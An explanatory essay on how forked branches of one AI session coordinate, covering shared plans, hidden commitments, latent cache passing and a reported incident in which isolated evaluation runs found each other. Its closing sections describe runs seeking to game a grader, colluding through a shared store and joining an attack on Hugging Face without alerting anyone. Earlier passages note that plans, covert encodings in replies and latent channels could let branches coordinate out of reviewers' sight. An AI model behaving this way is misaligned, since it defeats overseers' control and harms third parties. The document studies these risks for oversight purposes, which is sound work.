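Those results depend on what the model believes about its partner, and that belief can be unfounded. Some models cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two were the same model. Forked branches may have better grounds for that expectation than separate sessions with different users, because they share the evidence and reasoning from before the fork as well as the weights.

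### A long history in place of a short prompt

None of these experiments forked a long session. The copies shared a question, a set of rules or a page of instructions, and in the quiz their private notes differed from the start. Branches of a coding session may share over 100,000 tokens, and something in that history could make one option stand out.

The matching formula gives some idea of what to expect. Let $p(a \mid h)$ be the chance that a branch makes choice $a$ after history $h$, and let $\bar p(a)$ be its average over the histories that might occur. If two branches of one session face the same question, their average chance of matching is

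$$E\Big[\sum_a p(a \mid h)^2\Big] = \sum_a \bar p(a)^2 + \sum_a \mathrm{Var}\big(p(a \mid h)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the chance that two runs with separate histories match. The second is never negative, so sharing a history never lowers the average chance of a match. Suppose each run has to choose a file to leave a message in. After half of all histories, the model picks notes.md 90% of the time and todo.md 10% of the time. After the other half, it does the reverse. Two runs from unrelated sessions match 50% of the time, while two branches of one session match 82% of the time.

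This calculation assumes that the branches receive the same directive. If one has to write tests and the other has to check callers, each may see a different file as the natural choice, just as copies playing Alice and Bob disagreed about the light. One could test this directly by forking real sessions, asking each branch where it would leave a message for the others, and comparing their match rate with that of fresh subagents and of runs from unrelated sessions.

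## What does a plan written before the fork let the branches do?

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which helps when they need to agree but is a problem when they need to divide up work. A plan in the shared prefix can give the branches different parts, as long as each branch can tell which part is its own.

### Four branches and four tasks

Suppose four branches each pick one of four tasks, with nothing to distinguish them, so they all draw from the same probabilities. If each task is equally likely, the second branch avoids the first one's task with probability 3/4, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability 2/4, and the fourth picks the remaining task with probability 1/4. The branches therefore cover all four tasks only 9.4% of the time, and on average they leave 1.3 tasks undone.

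Even odds are the best case. For $N$ agents that draw independently from one distribution over $K$ targets, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that

$$P(\text{all differ}) \le \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right)$$

If two tasks have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance that all the branches choose different tasks depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum and product, and a larger product raises it. Replacing unequal $a$ and $b$ with their average keeps the sum the same and increases the product, so the chance is highest when all tasks are equally likely. With probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, four branches would cover all four tasks 5.8% of the time. The limit applies to every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the branches share one distribution.

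When two branches do the same work, the harm depends on the kind of work. *Parason* (2026) distinguishes subtasks, which are all needed for the final answer, from trials, which are competing attempts at one problem. Two branches that make the same trial waste some effort, but if they do the same subtask, another one may be left undone.

### Telling the branches apart

A numbered list of tasks in the prefix doesn't solve the problem by itself. Every branch reads the same list and ends up with the same probabilities, so the limit still applies. In *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023) study agents that can't tell whether they are agent 1 or agent 2, so they must all follow the same strategy. Like the identical taxis, two such agents that need to act differently can do no better than each tossing a coin.

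Now suppose each branch's directive also contains a different number from 1 to 4. The rule "take the task with your number" is the same for every branch but sends each one to a different task. If they all follow it, they always cover all four tasks.

The parent, or the software that creates the fork, has to assign these numbers. Branches could draw their own random numbers from a large range and almost never clash, but a branch that drew 83,112 wouldn't know whether that made it first or third without seeing the others' numbers. Models also make little use of randomness when they have it. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), identical agents on a grid tried to take different roles from their neighbors, and each could roll a die to decide its move. When an agent was stuck in a position that no single change would improve, Claude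 Opus 5.5 used the die to leave it in 21 of 96 cases, and three other models almost never did.

Anthropic ran into the symmetry problem when parallel copies of Claude wrote a C compiler. According to InfoQ (2026), no agent was in charge, and each copy usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. This worked while there were many separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and Anthropic reports that every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the remedy. Each copy tested the new compiler on a different set of kernel files, while GCC, an established compiler, handled the rest, so the copies saw different failures.

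### Role names, temperature and prediction

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of separating agents without communication. In their benchmark, DivvyBench, two copies of a Qwen model have ten steps to collect eight targets. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both agents pick them in the same step. The pair succeeds only if it collects all eight.

Role names alone helped little, because calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" doesn't assign targets to either. In a version where the agents had to split the targets, they completed no episodes at temperature 0. Both picked the same target, collided, and revised their choices in the same way.

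A higher temperature separates the agents on some steps, but not reliably. Two agents that sample from the same distribution can collect eight targets in the minimum four steps at most 27% of the time. The same randomness also separates them when they need to meet.

Asking each agent to predict its partner creates a different problem, because a copy predicting a copy mostly repeats its own reasoning. If both then move aside, they can collide again. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30% when they had to split.

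In the paper's own method, Theory of Scene, each agent has to work out from the visible scene whether a target needs one agent or both. It then puts the targets in an order its partner could also derive, such as alphabetical order, and takes the share its role name indicates. The table shows success rates at temperature 0.7.

| Method | Must split | Must meet | Some of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
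| Role names, ordinary reasoning | 41% | 97% | 57% | 65% |
| Role names and prediction | 73% | 87% | 54% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene, identical descriptions | 13% | 100% | 28% | 47% |
| Theory of Scene, role names | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the agents had distinct names, so even agents that reasoned well about the division needed something to tell them apart. With plain index labels, agents succeeded at splitting 93% of the time at temperature 0 and 99% at higher temperatures. Some failures came from prediction itself. When Yuan and colleagues added their instructions about roles and targets to the prediction method, success rose to 89% at splitting but fell to 69% at meeting, because each agent still acted on its own guess about the other.

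Theory of Scene averaged at least 98% on three other models, all with 26 billion parameters or fewer. But DivvyBench lets agents see after each step whether they collected anything and try again, while branches that work in separate copies of a repository may not discover a collision until someone merges their work.

A role can also work by forbidding something. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) found that a planner and an executor did different work only because of one prohibition in the planner's prompt. Without role prompts, both computed the same quantities. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers more support for prediction. Agents given personas and told to think about the others developed distinct, stable identities, but these differences alone did not improve the group's results.

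### The plan as a correlation device

In game theory, a correlation device is a signal that lets players link their choices. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a random process that picks an outcome and then gives each player a suggested action. In the simplest case, all the players see the same coin toss and base their actions on it. Players who each toss their own coin can't coordinate this way.

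A plan in the prefix works like the common coin toss. There are 24 ways to give four tasks to four branches, one each, and any of them works if every branch uses the same one. The model may pick one at random while it writes the plan, but every branch inherits that choice because it was made before the fork.

The suggestions can also differ and stay private. In one of Aumann's examples, two players each decide whether to yield. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without suggestions, the best equilibrium that treats them alike gives them an average of 4⅔ each. If a mediator instead chooses with equal probability between "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and tells each player only their own part, they average 5 each and neither gains by disobeying. A player told to yield knows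 that the other is equally likely to yield or not, so yielding earns 4 on average and refusing earns 3.5.

Aumann calls a device like this a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by ignoring their suggestion if the others follow theirs. A division of tasks meets this condition when the branches share a payoff, because a branch that switches to another's task leaves its own undone and lowers the payoff for all of them. A plan to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet it, because each player gets a higher payoff by defecting.

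### Tasks, rules and conventions

A plan for the two parser branches might read:

> Branch 1 writes the tests and branch 2 checks the callers. If you find another copy of the 365-day rule, replace it with a call to parser.py. Put open questions in questions.md.

The opening sentence divides the work, and it is the only part that requires the branches to know their numbers.

The instruction about the 365-day rule is conditional. A branch applies it to whatever it finds, so two branches can make compatible repairs to files the parent never opened. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), a coordinator who knows only what all the agents know gives them conditional rules like this one, much as the center of a team does. Sudhakara and Nayyar's coordinator has to give identical agents the same rule.

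The last sentence sets a convention, which works best when every branch treats it the same way. In the earlier example with two possible message files, branches of one session picked the same file 82% of the time. Naming the file in advance raises that to 100% if the branches comply, and also lets them share findings that no rule covers.

### Systems that plan before they fork

*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested forking and planning separately. Its lead agent divides a job into subtasks and estimates how many tokens each will take. Before a group of subtasks starts, the lead agent writes down the names, formats and interfaces they will share. The workers then fork from its session. On four writing tasks, the full system produced 42.9 words of finished work per second, compared with 30.9 when the workers didn't inherit the session and 32.6 without the written conventions. Those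 figures don't show how well the pieces fit together, although another model, acting as judge, gave the full system 98% for quality across nine tasks.

The conventions take time to write, so the system runs subtasks in parallel only when

$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i}{\max_i \tau_i + C} > 1.9$$

where $\tau_i$ is the estimated length of subtask $i$ and $C$ is the length of the conventions. For three subtasks of 3,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of conventions, the ratio is 2.25 and the workers run in parallel. With 2,000 tokens of conventions it is 1.8, so the lead agent does the subtasks itself, one after another. On a mathematics reference book whose four appendices referred heavily to the chapters, switching the appendices to one agent raised output from 34–41 words per second to 45–51.

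Software offers a clearer test of whether the pieces fit together. In an experiment from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent changes an invoice field from dollars to cents while another writes code that adds up invoices. Their files merge without conflict, but the total is wrong unless the second agent knows about the change. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs with no coordination, and it failed every time when the second agent got only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When a plan described the change before work began, all 15 Opus runs succeeded, as did 5 of 5 with GPT-5-Codex and 3 of 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

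The plan gave exact details and the warning didn't, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing mattered. Muku also checked whether agents stayed out of files that the plan assigned to others. All five did, but with so few agents, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 43%.

*CooperBench* (2026), however, found that coding agents told each other their plans but often failed to keep their promises or allow for what their partners were doing. Staying out of a file may be easier than delivering promised code that another agent depends on. One response is to compare each agent's code with a record of its commitments, as *AECP* (2026) does.

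### When a branch learns something new

A plan reflects only what the parent knew at the fork. Suppose it tells two branches to pass dates between their programs as text, and one branch discovers that date objects would work better but can't tell the other. The result is worth 1 if both use text, 3 if both use objects and 0 if they differ. Let $q$ be the chance that the other branch makes the same discovery and switches. Switching is worth $3q$ on average and keeping to the plan is worth $1-q$, so the branch should switch only if $q$ is above 1/4. Below that, it should follow the plan, even though it knows that both branches would do better with objects.

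A conditional rule helps only if every branch that needs to react can see whether its condition is met. In the earlier example with an old date format, only one branch opened the file that showed the format, so the other could not have learned which format to use from any rule written in advance.

Even irrelevant differences in what agents see can disrupt coordination. Yuan and colleagues gave the two agents the same targets in different orders. With ordinary reasoning, reversing one agent's list raised success at splitting from 41% to 95%, because the order happened to distinguish the agents. Success at meeting fell from 97% to zero. With Theory of Scene, success stayed at 92% or higher on both tasks, but a shuffled list lowered success on mixed episodes from 99% to 81%. A written plan that specified the order would remove this source of disagreement.

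Branches can also lose part of the plan when they compact their contexts, since a summary may omit a rule that hasn't mattered yet. If each of eight summaries has a 95% chance of keeping a rule, and the losses are independent, all eight keep it only about 66% of the time. According to ArthurChiao's translation of Anthropic's account of its research system, the lead agent saves its plan to memory to avoid a similar loss, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens.

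If branches can reread a plan that someone may have revised, they also have a way to communicate. *APWA* (2026) lets a manager agent change its parallel plan while it explores a task. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), by contrast, branches can't observe or modify one another. The software keeps the changes from the first branch to commit and discards the rest. That suits competing attempts, but it would discard necessary work if the branches had different subtasks.

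Conflicting interests weaken a plan further. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, give a game in which two players can get 3 each without a device. They would average 4 each with a device that picks one of three outcomes, worth 3 and 3, 7 and 2, or 2 and 7. Both do best to commit to the device beforehand, but a player who learns that their part pays 2 could get 4 by breaking the agreement. Similarly, a parent writes its plan before the branches learn their parts, and each branch acts afterward. Software can enforce some parts of a plan, for example by denying access to a file, but the rest depends on the branches continuing to follow it.

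### Teamwork, collusion and a readable plan

The features of a plan that help a legitimate team would also help branches that coordinate against their instructions. Copies in Tan and colleagues' quiz had to guess which wiki page the others would use, and an agreement made before a fork would have removed that guesswork. Conditional rules could also link actions that look unrelated to someone who sees only one branch. A reviewer has to check what the branches would do under the plan and whether the user or developer allowed it, because the plan's structure doesn't show whether it is acceptable.

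A written plan makes the branches easier to oversee because they all inherit the same text. A monitor can read the plan once, before any branch acts, and the developer can then change it or cancel the fork. The monitor can also compare each branch's work with the plan. If a branch edits a file assigned to another branch, the monitor can ask why. The edit may be justified, since the branch may have found a mistake in the plan.

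Someone who reads the plan won't see coordination that the branches work out for themselves. Yuan and colleagues' agents started with a method and separately derived the same division of work, so there was no finished plan to inspect beforehand. Branches may also coordinate through shared habits, messages sent after the fork, or an inherited decision that the model never put into words.

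## Can the shared context hold a decision that was never written down?

While a model processes the text before a fork, its internal calculations might already settle a decision that it hasn't written down. Suppose the parent working on the date parser has decided to replace the leap-year check with a library function, but forks before saying so. Both branches could then act on that decision, even though someone reading the shared text wouldn't find it there.

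Apart from rounding, the text and the weights determine the KV cache, so an unwritten decision must be one that the model reaches whenever it processes that text. It can't be the result of a random draw, because every draw adds a token to the text. If a model replies "done" when told to think of a number, it can't have picked 3 in one run and 8 in another with identical text, but it could have picked 7 in both. A hidden commitment would be a choice like this, fixed before the fork and used by every branch but absent from the text.

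### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) used the game of twenty questions to argue that chatbots don't commit to a choice they haven't written down. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose the object at the start. A chatbot, they wrote, makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, and at the end names any object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, which is a simple way to fork the run, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. This couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

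A single conversation may not reveal whether a choice was fixed in advance. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated a game in which a host scores guesses at a secret five-digit number. One host fixed its number in advance. Another picked a new number for every guess, chosen at random from those that fit all its earlier answers. Neither host ever contradicted itself, and both kinds of game lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

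### The forking test

Suppose that a model, when asked which number it thought of, answers 7 in 60% of cases, 6 in 20%, 4 in 10% and 8 in 10%. A researcher starts many conversations with different small talk, asks the model in each to think of a number, then forks every conversation and questions the branches separately. The table compares a model that has only these habits with two that commit to a number without writing it down. One commits to a number that depends on the small talk, with the same overall frequencies, and the other always commits to 7.

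| Chance that | Habit only | Number depends on the small talk | Always 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches of one conversation name the same number | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Branches of two different conversations name the same number | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| One branch's number fits its sibling's answer to "Is it odd?" | 52% | 100% | 100% |

Evidence for a hidden commitment therefore requires branches of one conversation to match more often than branches of different conversations. A high match rate alone is not enough. If a model always says 7, this test can't distinguish a commitment from a very strong habit.

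Even a gap between the two rates doesn't prove that a decision was made before the fork, because a conversation can change what a model tends to choose. In the earlier example with two possible message files, branches of one session matched more often than runs from separate sessions, but the shared history might have made one file stand out only when each branch came to choose.

The same distinction applies to people. Someone who nearly always says 7 when asked for a number has a tendency to choose 7, whether or not anyone has asked. If she writes 7 on a card and seals it in an envelope, she has made a commitment, and her answers to later questions about the number all depend on the card. The equivalent in a model would be an internal state that exists before the question is asked and determines the answers to many different questions. Asking one branch for the number and another whether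 it is odd gives some evidence of such a state. A more direct test is to change the state and see whether all the answers change to match.

### What the branches answer

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. After a standard acknowledgement, they asked whether it was a particular number, running 200 trials for each of the ten numbers. Every trial began with the same text, so the trials were equivalent to branches of one prefix. If an honest model had fixed its number, the rates at which it answered "yes" for each number would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they answered "no" almost every time.

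For one version of GPT-4o, the yes rates across the ten questions added up to 1.085, close to the ideal total of 1. The model answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, with lower rates for the other numbers. If ten branches each got a different one of the ten questions, these rates would produce exactly one yes only 49% of the time, none 24% of the time, and two or more 27% of the time. A model with a fixed number would produce exactly one yes every time. The total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

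A model can deny every candidate even when it has a choice to report. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) required models to write their chosen object in a separate field of every reply, so each branch inherited the choice as text. When the prompt threatened shutdown for losing, Qwen-3-235B still denied every remaining candidate in 42% of games, while GPT-4o never did.

Asking directly for the choice avoids some of this problem. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. This is evidence that the text had not determined a choice even implicitly, since the answers would then have favored one option. The models could keep to a secret choice once it was in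 the text. When the context stated one, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let the model sample a choice and then added it to the history, about 99% of branches followed it.

Forking at several points in a conversation gives similar results. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) forked guessing games after every turn and asked each new branch for the secret target. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game, with or without reasoning. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov replies that there may have been no earlier choice to drift from, and found that the changes almost disappeared when the context contained a choice.

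Training can make the answers steadier. When Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its answer probabilities close to those in the first branch, the share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. The model might have learned to settle on a number early, or training might only have made its most likely number even more likely.

### Reasoning that later turns can't see

Many models now reason in text that the user doesn't see. A number in that text counts as written down for the model, but later branches inherit it only if the software keeps the reasoning. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI's guidance describes conversations that discard reasoning after each turn, although developers can choose to keep it. Newer Claude models keep it by default.

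In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements with a forking test. The model either hosted the word-guessing game Hangman or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the software forked the conversation, asked one branch to reveal the secret, and asked others to confirm or deny five candidates that all fit the conversation. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed, and failed if it had openly stated the secret before the fork. Each figure is the pass rate over 50 games.

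| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while the larger GPT-OSS often confirmed several words in Hangman. As the patient, Qwen3 32B tended to reveal its illness. In Hangman, three of the four models did about as well with a short private note, which the software made them update every turn, as they did when all their reasoning was kept.

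Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation can't answer consistently about a secret that the conversation leaves open. If two secrets both fit the conversation, the model's next reply has the same probabilities whichever is true, so it can't be right for both. The proof assumes that either secret could be the true one. It therefore rules out a secret that varies between runs with identical text, but a model that always settled on "jazz" after a given opening could still answer consistently.

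Recent consumer products can fail to keep an unwritten decision even without a fork. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted itself, for the first time between the fourth and seventh turns.

Discarded reasoning could still affect the branches through the visible text. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could encode its chosen object in the conversation. For example, it could indicate which of ten numbers it picked by using one of ten ways to say "ready". Branches with the same weights might read the code, while a person would see only a polite reply. None of the number games demonstrates this.

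### Planning in activations

Research on models' internal activity gives better evidence of unwritten decisions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming second line, which the model ended with "rabbit". Patterns of internal activity linked to that word, called features, were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed those features, the new line ended in "habit". As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) explains, this change shows that the features helped cause the original ending. If a run forked at that line break, every branch would start with a leaning toward "rabbit" that the text doesn't contain.

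Other models don't all work this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But information can be present in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without affecting what it writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three model families they studied. When they replaced those activations, the rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly found that larger models begin the second line with little planning. In one example from Qwen-3 14B, features for the approaching end of the line became active about halfway through it. If such a model were forked at the line break, the branches would share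 a word to rhyme with, but probably not a chosen ending.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models given two documents that supported different answers. While Qwen was forming its answer, a simple measurement of its activations identified which document it would follow, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measurements at the end of the prompt identified the document much less reliably. The choice therefore seems to become clear mostly after an ordinary fork would have separated the branches.

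Anthropic describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, called the J-space, that let the model think about a concept without writing it down and report it when asked. A model could keep a decision there, but this doesn't show that it makes one when told to think of a number. The rhymes and the number games may differ because choosing a rhyme early helps a model write the words leading up to it, while choosing a number early doesn't help it write "DONE". In a coding session, a model might similarly settle on a design before describing it, because the design affects the next lines of code. Testing this would require forking real sessions, since couplets and number games are much shorter and simpler.

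A reader can't see an unwritten plan of this kind, but someone with the model's weights can still find it by running the model on the same text and examining its activations, or by sampling many branches and seeing what they do.

### Passing on internal states instead of text

Some newer systems let a model work without writing text at every step. In latent reasoning, the software feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input instead of sampling a token. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes Coconut, an early method of this kind, and two systems that extend the idea to several agents. Interlat sends compressed internal states between agents, and LatentMAS gives them a shared working memory.

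*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses four agents that run on one model. The first three each do several steps of latent reasoning and pass their accumulated KV cache to the next agent. Only the fourth writes an answer. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), the software joins one agent's cache to the cache of another agent's system prompt, then renumbers the positions so the second agent can continue from both as one sequence.

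Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes, while different models usually need a learned translation. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a connection between models to provide this translation. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends two models' caches for the same prompt in a fixed proportion, which needs no training but requires the caches to have the same shape.

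If several branches started from a cache like this, their visible text might no longer determine what they share. A branch could receive the cache of a document that appears nowhere in its own text, although a log of the sender's text would reveal the source. Latent reasoning leaves no words to read. If it involves no random step, someone with the weights can still reproduce the state from the starting text and the number of steps. But if the software adds random noise and doesn't record it, two runs with identical text could settle on different choices, and each could pass its choice to all its branches. Ordinary forks with identical text can't differ in this way. *Cache-to-Cache* suggests that sending caches without text could improve privacy by exposing less of the content, but reviewers would also have less to read.

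These systems show that one agent can continue from another's internal state, but not that several branches would all get the same decision from it. The forking test could check this by starting one set of branches from the latent memory and another from the visible text alone. If the model had the number habits in the earlier example, a match rate of 100% in the first set and 42% in the second would be strong evidence that the latent memory contained the choice.

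## What happened when parallel runs of one evaluation found each other?

In July 2026, about 1,200 runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These runs had not forked from a long session, so the incident shows how closely runs can cooperate when they start with little text in common.

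Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed account of how the runs behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the runs' private reasoning. Because this was far too much for three people to read, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident, do most of the analysis. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the run it was reading about. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

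### How the runs met

Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, a model must attack a program through one specified flaw, but some of the flaws can't be used to attack the program. Runs stuck on such tasks explored their surroundings and found traces of other runs in a shared software store. Late on July 8, one run left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 runs had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

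Most of these runs wanted credit for tasks they couldn't solve properly. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject improper solutions, though Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. Because of this belief, the runs organized large projects to learn how the grading worked, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn more from its private data. They had drawn the wrong conclusion from the published paper about ExploitGym, and newcomers picked it up from the message board. The agreement of hundreds of runs was therefore no better evidence here than agreement among branches that inherit the same mistake.

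### What the runs had in common

About 95% of the runs on the board used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar instructions, and some had the same task. Runs with the same task were like branches that fork at the end of the prompt, while runs with different tasks had even less in common. Each run then built up its own context, and many transcripts reached millions of tokens.

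The first message gave only an abbreviated program name, a task number and a few words about the problem. Wijk and colleagues often saw runs understand such messages immediately. They suggest that the runs could fill in the missing context because they used the same or a similar model and had similar tasks.

The runs also had some of the same ideas separately. The founder of the main board didn't know that another board had already existed for about five hours. Two runs independently invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. Shared habits didn't make the idea catch on, though. Nobody used the first mailbox, and the second inventor looked for a mailbox belonging to another run with the same task and found none. Mailboxes spread after other runs saw them in use and copied them, much as posting spread by precedent in Tan and colleagues' wiki game.

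### Exact duplicates

The run that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second run with the same task arrived with a much larger budget for further work. It chose a similar name with a different ending so that others could tell the two apart. It introduced itself as an exact duplicate and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the second run "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings. The second run regarded the founder as its predecessor and skipped a check the founder had already made.

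The duplicate then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

This handover resembled a parent agent briefing a fresh subagent. Because the runs shared a task, the notes were useful, but the duplicate learned only what the founder wrote down. The founder kept running and later read on the board about results from a line of work its duplicate had helped start, which it had to test for itself. By then the two runs had the same task and probably the same weights, but different knowledge.

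The closest thing to a fork happened when technical faults returned some runs to an earlier state. The messages those runs had sent stayed on the board, and one run found its own messages there but didn't remember sending them. In effect, that run was a second branch reading notes from a first branch that had ended.

Runs could also take over roles from runs that had stopped. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs stopped at once, probably because something outside the test ended them. All eleven runs that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, but a different run was coordinating others on July 13.

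### Helping the group at a cost

Each run had its own task to pass, unlike the members of a team in the economist's sense, so it is informative that the runs helped one another. Wijk and colleagues found that most runs shared discoveries freely, even when they had nothing obvious to gain. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no runs that took from the group while avoiding common work.

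Some runs tried experiments that could ruin their own task. One announced a risky test and never reported back, and its transcript ends just afterwards. The other runs then warned against repeating the test.

Many volunteers had little to lose, though. Suppose a run has a chance $s$ of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chance of each of $n$ other runs by $d$. If the run cares equally about everyone's results, it should volunteer when

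$$nd > s$$

If a run values every run's success equally, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each, it should volunteer whenever its own chance of success, $s$, is below 30%. A run that cares only about its own task would refuse unless $s$ were zero, in which case it would be indifferent. Many volunteers were almost out of budget or thought they had already disqualified themselves, so even a slight wish to help would have been enough to make them volunteer. One with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

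In other cases, a run's own task conflicted more clearly with the group's interest. One run promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word for the sake of hundreds of others. The first run reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently agreed, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that it carried out the experiment. The run that first proposed a different kind of experiment canceled its own attempt shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Runs that shared a single payoff might disagree about the facts, but they wouldn't need promises or appeals to fairness.

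### Names, vetoes and one refusal

A name on the board usually belonged to one run. On July 13, a run admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some runs then began to sign their messages cryptographically so readers could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, at least 19 runs had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, one run seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

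The runs also developed rules for shared work, with holds, owners and vetoes. When a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then uploaded a copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The runs weren't always this careful. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, and another complained that someone had changed shared work during a hold.

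The runs' use of names, signatures and holds shows that they had separate contexts, but not that they had separate aims. Runs with identical aims can still overwrite each other's files or misjudge who wrote a message.

One run vetoed another's plan, which could be better evidence of separate judgment, though both runs had the same worry. The first run considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system) and asked the board for consent. Another run vetoed the email for that reason, and the first obeyed. Because they shared the worry, the veto may have been more like drawing a second sample from one model to settle a close decision.

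Wijk and colleagues describe only one run that declined to take part in the attack at all, because it judged the activity malicious. Of the 533 runs active on the board while the attack grew, more than 90% joined. The analysis found three to six runs that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 runs had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Something the runs shared must therefore have kept them silent. It could have been their training, or it could have been their situation, since some saw no way to reach anyone. Others reasoned that reporting wasn't their task.

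### Why 100 runs joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in the reasoning of 100 runs that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. A run could have several motives.

| Motive in the run's reasoning | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
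| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these runs had a reason that would also make sense for a run working alone. Only a quarter referred to an assignment or a division of labor, which suggests that the coordinators weren't simply directing the rest. The figure of 21 for helping peers is harder to interpret, because a run that took cooperation for granted might not have mentioned it.

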